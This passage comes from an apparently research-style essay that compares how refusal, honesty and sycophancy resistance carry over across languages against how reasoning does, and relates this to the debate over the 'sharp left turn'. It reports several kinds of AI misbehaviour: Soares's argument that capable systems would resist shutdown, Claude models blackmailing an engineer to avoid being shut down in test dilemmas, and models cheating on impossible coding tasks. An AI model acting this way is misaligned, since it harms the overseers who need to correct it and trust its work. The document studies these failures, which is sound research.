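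| Llama 3.1 70B | Harmless replies to harmful requests | 99.95% | 91.8% | 0.92 | about 160 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Global MMLU | 72.9% | 61.3% | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusing harmful requests | 85.6% | 28.8% | 0.34 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 59.7% | 27.4% | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Not siding with a mistaken user | 73.7% | 57.5% | 0.78 | 1.6 |

The Llama figures come from the RefusEU experiment, after English-only refusal training, and the less-resourced language is Lithuanian. Refusal carried over better than knowledge when measured by retention, but far worse when measured by the error multiple. One more harmful answer in English would have more than halved the figure of 160. The reference for knowledge is the average over 11 languages. English alone would probably score higher, which would make the retention of knowledge even lower.

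In Qwen, refusal appears to have carried over less well than maths on both measures. This is striking because the model's high refusal rate in well-resourced languages should have made refusal look better on the retention measure.

However, the Qwen figures come from three separate studies that used different languages. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Telugu for maths, but a set of six that included Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba for refusal. In medium-resource languages, Qwen still refused 74.4% of harmful requests, a retention of 0.87. If Bengali and Telugu behave more like the medium-resource languages, the ranking could reverse.

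The comparison is closer in Swahili. Qwen's maths retention was 0.24, and Ifebi and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 model refused only 4% of harmful Swahili prompts. Refusal therefore had lower retention than maths, unless that model refused fewer than 17% of the English prompts. This supports the ranking in the table for one language, though the prompts were chosen to differ only subtly from harmless ones, which made refusal harder.

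The retention of 0.78 for sycophancy overstates how well the behaviour carries over to other languages. Rescaling the scores so that guessing between the two replies counts as zero lowers retention to 0.32, close to the figure for refusal.

### Knowledge and refusal in Claude

Anthropic tests its models on both knowledge and harmful requests in several languages. Its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 give averages over the tested languages instead of separate scores. Those averages can't show how well Claude refuses harmful requests in Hindi, for example, but they limit how large the gap between English and the other languages could be.

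Suppose a test covers n languages that count equally and the average score is A, expressed as a share. The other languages look worst relative to English if the English score is perfect. Average retention outside English is therefore at least

(nA − 1) / (n − 1).

The table applies this to the results Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. MILU tests knowledge, including knowledge of Indian culture, in English and ten Indian languages. A reply to a harmful request counts as harmless if it does not help with the harm.

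| Test | Languages | Average score | Lowest possible average retention outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | 42 | 94.0% | 0.94 |
| MILU | 11 | 93.0% | 0.92 |
| Harmless replies, model alone | 7 | 94.67% | 0.94 |
| Harmless replies, on Claude.ai | 7 | 99.53% | 0.99 |

The last row includes the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on Claude.ai. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without them and 0.34% with them, so it did not achieve these scores by refusing everything.

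On Claude.ai, refusal probably carries over from English to other languages better than knowledge does. Knowledge could carry over equally well only if the English score on Global MMLU was below about 94.6%, barely half a point above the average for all 42 languages. That is unlikely because the test includes low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, which would normally pull the average well below the English score.

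But the two tests cover very different languages. The harmful requests were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs. Refusal was therefore tested in easier languages, and the results can't show whether it would still carry over better than capabilities in Yoruba.

An average harmful-answer rate across seven languages can also hide a much higher rate in one of them. If the other six had no failures, that language's rate could in theory be as high as 3.3% on Claude.ai and 37% for the model alone.

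The error multiple can't be calculated from the averages. If Fable 5.1 alone gave harmful answers to 4% of the English requests, its average rate in the other six languages would be 1.4 times as high. If the English rate was 1%, the multiple would be about 6. On Global MMLU, the same two English error rates would give multiples of 1.5 and about 6. Whichever test has the lower English error rate would have the higher multiple, so publishing the English scores would be enough to rank the two.

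### Behaviours and abilities side by side

The next table lists the main results. Retention is usually relative to English, but in some low-resource results it is relative to the high-resource average. An empty cell means the studies covered so far have no suitable figure. The studies also define high-resource and low-resource languages differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

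| | Transfer ratio: high-resource | Transfer ratio: low-resource | Retention: high-resource | Retention: low-resource | Kind of evidence and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | | | | |
| Reasoning | 0.79–0.88 | 0.67–0.88 | 0.67–0.99 | 0.11–0.92 | Training experiments on small and mid-sized models, which could often reason in English |
| Recall of facts | | | 0.61–0.67 | | Audit of leading models from early 2025. The 12 languages include some medium-resource ones |
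| Subject knowledge | | | | | Audits of Claude. Only averages over all languages, with retention of at least 0.94 |
| **Alignment behaviours** | | | | | |
| Refusal | 0.74–0.78 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.34–0.99 | Training experiment and audits of open models. The training may have revived old refusals |
| Truthful answers | 0.68–1.08 (Spanish) | 0.43–0.54 (Basque) | 0.94 (Spanish) | 0.72 (Basque) | Open models before and after post-training, which may have included these languages |
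| Not lying under pressure | | | | | Audits of Claude, with one overall rate per model |
| Resisting sycophancy | 1.10–1.38 (several languages pooled) | | 0.94–1.15 | 0.66–1.01 | Training experiment and audits. The low-resource audit did not check understanding |
| Persona | 0.77–0.89 for more extraversion, 0.14–0.18 for less | | 0.85 (similarity of activations) | 0.58 (similarity of activations) | Merged models in Korean and Chinese, and internal measurements affected by role-playing skill |

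The refusal results cover two different sets of languages. The transfer ratios come from European languages such as Slovak and Latvian, as do the higher figures (0.82–0.99) in the low-resource retention column. The lower figures in that column (0.34–0.74) come from languages such as Khmer and Sinhala.

Refusal and reasoning have similar transfer ratios, which is a less favourable result for refusal than the RefusEU experiment first suggested. The difference comes from the lower starting rates outside English. As a share of the starting rate, the reduction was 98% as large in other high-resource languages as in English, and 87–96% as large in the low-resource European languages. By that measure, refusal carried over better than reasoning.

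Starting rates distort the sycophancy ratios in the opposite direction. Before training, the models were more sycophantic in the multilingual tests than in English, so there was more sycophancy to remove. As a share of the starting rate, the multilingual reduction was 95–103% as large as the English one.

In low-resource languages, the results vary widely and depend more on the model and language than on whether the test measures capability or alignment. The table therefore doesn't show that either one generally carries over better to these languages.

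### Does the comparison change with model size?

In small open models, both ability and refusal rates drop sharply in low-resource languages. These models misunderstand many of the requests, so it is often hard to tell how much of the drop in refusals comes from the drop in ability.

The ability gap is much smaller in the strongest models. On school maths in Swahili, retention was 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter s1. If a model like GPT-5 answered harmful requests in Swahili that it refused in English, a failure to understand the requests would be a poor explanation.

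So far, audits of stronger models have not found a consistent drop in refusal outside English. Over a third of the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested were least safe in English, unlike the small models that Aziz and colleagues studied. But Zhang and colleagues tested models of different sizes, so their results can't show exactly where the pattern changes.

Controlled training gives mixed evidence on the effect of model size. In *Donors and Recipients*, gains on the same test in other languages averaged 1.00 point for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, 1.38 for the middle group and 1.54 for those with at least seven billion. Gemma gained the most of the three model families but had no models in the largest group, so differences between families don't explain why larger models gained more. These averages again combine truthfulness with ability, so they can't show whether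 size helps one more than the other. In the RefusEU experiment, the 70B model kept giving more harmful answers in low-resource languages than the 8B model did, but the 8B model had also become much worse at ordinary tasks.

Greater capability does not automatically improve refusal in frontier models either. Fable 5.1 answered 94.0% of the Global MMLU questions correctly, compared with 89.0% for Sonnet 5. Without the Claude.ai instructions, however, Fable 5.1 also had a higher harmful-answer rate across the seven languages, at 5.3% compared with 3.3%. Sonnet 5 had given slightly more harmful answers than the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced that increase mainly to advice about illegal drugs, where replies meant to reduce harm sometimes included specific doses. It found a similar pattern in Fable 5.1, which sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details.

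Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that these failures were concentrated in particular languages. They may reflect a change in how the models handle drug questions in all languages, including English. If so, the weakness is in the behaviour the models learned rather than in how well it carries over to other languages.

The result therefore seems to differ between small and frontier models, but the evidence is incomplete where the difference matters most. Anthropic already measures Claude's knowledge in Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Testing Claude on harmful and harmless requests in the same languages, and publishing the scores beside the English ones, would show whether its refusal behaviour carries over to them as well as its knowledge does.

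## What evidence from languages can show about the general claim

Suppose a study found that a model's refusals carried over to Swahili much less well than its reasoning did. Anyone who took this as evidence that capabilities generalize further than alignment would have to accept four premises:

1. A change of language is the kind of change in circumstances that the claim is about.
2. The study measured ability and conduct fairly.
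3. Conduct fell where ability did not.
4. The same would happen in larger changes.

Someone who concluded that Soares is wrong because refusals carried over well would need much the same premises. Whether those premises hold depends partly on the reason for expecting capabilities and alignment to generalize differently.

### Why Soares expects capabilities to go further

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He calls this general competence an "attractor well", a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. He calls the goals the system uses its competence for a "free parameter", because nothing pushes them as strongly towards what its developers intended. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that a goal that fits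 the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere produces no such error.

Soares also expects greater capability to undermine aligned behaviour. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. Its developers may have trained it to accept shutdown, but Soares expects the system to stop accepting it once it reasons well enough to see that shutdown conflicts with its goal.

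This is why he isn't reassured by models that answer moral questions well. Understanding a goal doesn't make a system adopt it. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, he notes, but a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes.

Critics dispute his comparison with human evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans leapt ahead because culture eased a bottleneck that AI training lacks. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*,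 questions the example of condoms. Similar devices are at least 5,000 years old, so humans have long been able to avoid having children, yet their numbers have still grown.

### Why Millidge expects the reverse

Most of Beren Millidge's reasons rest on the idea that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model that scores answers is often a small addition to a much larger model. A system that judges outcomes can also be cautious in a simple way, by treating an outcome as bad when it is unsure. Finally, people constantly write about their values, so a model can learn them from ordinary text.

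These are all reasons to expect good judgment. Millidge admits he doesn't fully understand how training gets values into the parts of a system that act without planning.

Experiments across languages can test separately whether a model judges well and whether it behaves well. Judgment carries over fairly well in reward models and in the models that Aziz and colleagues studied. The latter usually recognized harmful prompts in low-resource languages but refused fewer than half of them. These results support Millidge's claim about judging but weaken the inference that a model that judges well will also behave well.

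The same result counts against his point about caution. A cautious model would refuse more often in languages it reads poorly, but these models refused fewer harmful requests in those languages. Developers could build in more caution, but ordinary training doesn't seem to have produced it.

The evidence from languages still gives Millidge's view some support. A few dozen examples in the target language closed about half of the refusal gap, so getting a model to act on its judgment may take fairly few examples. A developer can also use the judgment directly, in a separate filter that only has to recognize harmful requests. But models sometimes fail to detect the harm at all, as they seemed to in Yoruba and Zulu.

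### Is a new language the right kind of change?

Soares's claim is about a large growth in ability, and translating a prompt doesn't make a model more capable. A commenter on Pope's essay raised a similar objection. Pope had listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in how developers build models, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair. The commenter replied that the worry is about what a model becomes able to do, and asked whether a model's training on human feedback would still work once it learned to translate accurately between English and French.

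The commenter thought new abilities had not so far conflicted with alignment techniques. But the evolutionary argument is that a future group of abilities will arrive close together and have a much larger combined effect. Another participant answered that Pope's comparison was about a different danger, AI systems that do AI research.

In the commenter's example, the model gains a language. In nearly all the experiments on refusal, the model's command of the language is fixed and only the prompt changes. An experiment closer to the claim would start with an assistant that refuses reliably in English but can't read, say, Tigrinya. Researchers would teach it Tigrinya from ordinary text, with no safety examples, and test both comprehension and refusal as it learned. They would also need to keep testing its refusals in English, because the extra training might weaken those too. If the model came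 to understand harmful requests in Tigrinya well before it began to refuse them, its capability in the language would have developed faster than its alignment behaviour.

Even this would be a small gain in ability compared with the one Soares has in mind. Steven Byrnes explains why the difference matters in his January 2025 review of the dispute. He attributes open-ended progress to generating ideas, selecting among them and building on them. When a system does all of this without human help, its discoveries keep giving it new options and so change its circumstances. It can use experiments and logic to find out which ideas are true, but it has no comparable way to find out which ones are good.

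Byrnes imagines a designer who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago, including a taste for sweet food and an urge to explore. The designer returns to find people drinking Coca-Cola and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. The drives are unchanged, but people now satisfy them with inventions the designer did not foresee.

Byrnes thinks both sides have a point. People can have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. An AI that has absorbed such preferences could therefore still behave well when it goes beyond what humans know how to do, as Millidge expects. Soares worries that the preferences might not survive a long period in which the AI develops new ideas by itself. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about that. He judged that the models released by then did not make this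 kind of progress to any significant degree, though that judgment is now almost two years old.

Writing a harmful request in Yoruba instead of English gives a model no new options. On Byrnes's account, language experiments therefore mainly test whether a trained preference still guides a model when its inputs look unfamiliar. That still matters for Soares's prediction that good conduct will turn out to be shallow. If a model understands a request equally well in English and Korean but refuses it only in English, its refusal depended on something besides the harm.

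### Were ability and conduct measured fairly?

Safety training outside English is rare, so a model that reasons better than it refuses in Swahili may have had more relevant training in reasoning. The gap would then reflect what the developer trained, and would be weak evidence about which of the two generalizes better.

Experiments that add only English training largely avoid this problem. In these experiments, refusal and reasoning carried over to other languages about equally well, though the training may have partly restored refusal behaviour that the models had learned earlier.

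A low harmful-answer rate can also mislead, because a reply may be harmless only because the model tried to answer and failed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* sorted harmless replies by type. For models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up 70.1% of harmless replies in English but 23.3–60.8% in six other languages, while failed attempts made up 23.8% in English and 37.5–71.2% in the others. In larger models, refusal was the most common harmless reply in every language. A low harmful-answer rate is therefore much better evidence of good conduct in larger models than in smaller ones.

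Refusals of harmless requests also need checking in each language, because an average over languages can hide opposite changes. Neuwinger and colleagues left 16 languages, including Basque and Armenian, out of their multilingual safety training. After the training, all three models they trained refused harmless prompts more often in Basque, by 5 to 10 percentage points, but less often in Armenian.

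### Did conduct fall where ability did not?

This premise has the weakest support, because small open models usually lost much of both their reasoning ability and their refusals in low-resource languages. The strongest possible exception is Swahili, where a Qwen2.5 model seemed to recognize harmful requests without refusing them. But a Qwen2.5 model also did poorly at maths in Swahili, and recognizing that a request is harmful takes much less ability than carrying it out.

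Soares's claim is about systems that remain highly competent while their conduct fails, and a model that can barely do arithmetic in Swahili is a poor example of one. This holds even if recognising a harmful request is the only ability a refusal needs, which is a reasonable point when the question is why the model failed to refuse.

A better test would pair each harmful request with a harmless task of similar difficulty in the same language. Testers would then count refusals only where the model could do the harmless task. Frontier models are the best subjects, because their ability drops least in low-resource languages.

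### Would larger changes go the same way?

Soares expects alignment scores to improve before the trouble starts, so a good result in a small change is roughly what he would predict anyway. How much such a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view:

odds after = odds before × P(result | Soares is right) / P(result | Soares is wrong).

Suppose someone gives Soares a 50% chance of being right. They think refusals have a 70% chance of carrying over well to other languages if he is right, and an 80% chance if he is wrong. Finding that refusals carry over well would lower the chance that he is right to 47%, and finding that they carry over badly would raise it to 60%. With numbers like these, a failure to carry over is more informative than a success, provided the model didn't fail just because it understands the language poorly.

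The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives another reason for caution about good results. It argues that people could still check what the models of its time were doing by reading their transcripts, so the difficulty of overseeing systems beyond human understanding had not yet arisen. It is harder to make models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Refusals in Slovak are easy to check with a translator, so good results there may not show how models would behave in those cases.

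Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He admits he can't say in advance what those thresholds would be. Until such evidence exists, the best available guide to larger changes is how well alignment training has worked under changes other than language.

### From stories about AI to realistic tests

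In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a case in which the effect of training faded quickly. The researchers tested midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents describing AIs that chose to behave well and a second on documents describing AIs that behaved badly. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in maths, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

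On multiple-choice questions close in content to the training documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test, the model trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. When the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly. Their general abilities were about equal throughout.

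The researchers call these results preliminary. They used one set of documents and one model size, and the documents may have been too few to have a lasting effect.

### From chat to action

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. The models then sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They could already use tools, but their safety training had hardly covered tool use. This training gap is much like the one between English and Swahili, so the bad behaviour may not show that capabilities carry over better than alignment does.

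The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with replies that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A version of that data nearly three times as large | about 1% |
| Chats advising users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
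| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training on cases like those in the test corrected the model's behaviour on the test but did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit. Training on the advice chats improved the audit results too, using only 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as many as the largest set of dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can be more effective than only showing it the right ones.

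Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's documents had no lasting effect. One possible reason is that Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's covered only maths, coding and reasoning. Another is that Anthropic's texts described the model's own character.

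These findings suggest an experiment on language. Adding Swahili refusals to the training data resembles training on the test, and it might not change honesty or sycophancy in Swahili. English examples that explain why a request is harmful might carry over further than bare refusals. Researchers could compare the two kinds of example by using the same requests for both.

### From health to everything else

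The broadest transfer appears in OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on the ordinary data.

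The new training raised the score on held-out conversations of the same kind from 40.6% to 60.7%. It also raised scores on 44 of 53 independent tests, though only 30 of these gains were statistically significant. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. When the researchers limited the new conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, it avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, while the comparison model did so 13.6% of the time.

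The rewards seem to have mattered more than the conversations. A comparison model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on the ten tests the researchers chose for this check. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused more often in the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

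Abilities held up too, with scores rising by 4.7 points on a test of graduate-level science and by 7.1 on a test of software engineering. This is some evidence against the idea that good conduct inevitably stays narrow while ability spreads. But the training did not make the model vastly more capable, so the results don't show what would happen if it did.

### Is language an easy case?

Alignment behaviours probably carry over to other high-resource languages as well as capabilities do, because little changes except the wording and models seem to share one refusal feature across these languages. In the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, where the training and test requests covered the same kinds of crime, refusal had a transfer ratio of 0.74–0.78. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a gain of 9.1 points on independent tests and 20.1 on their own, which gives a comparable ratio of about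 0.45. The comparison is rough because the tests use different scales, but it is consistent with alignment behaviours transferring better to a new language than to a new kind of situation.

Low-resource languages are harder, but much of the difficulty comes from the model's weak understanding of them. The change Soares describes is hard in a different way, because the system understands its new circumstances very well.

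Good refusals in German are therefore weak evidence that alignment would survive a large increase in ability. A frontier model that understood Swahili well but regularly complied with harmful requests in it would be more informative, because its alignment would have failed under a change of language, which should be easy to handle.

Researchers could also measure how far each language lies from the training data, using the distance that Li and colleagues linked to the spread of malicious answers. Before the harmful training, that distance had almost no correlation with how malicious the answers were (about −0.07). The same method could compare how far a Spanish request, a Swahili request and an English tool-use task each lie from a set of English refusal examples. If refusals held up in Swahili even though the Swahili request lay further away than the tool-use task, carrying over to another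 language would be a harder test than it looks. Researchers would still need to check comprehension, because a prompt the model doesn't understand can also lie far from the training examples.
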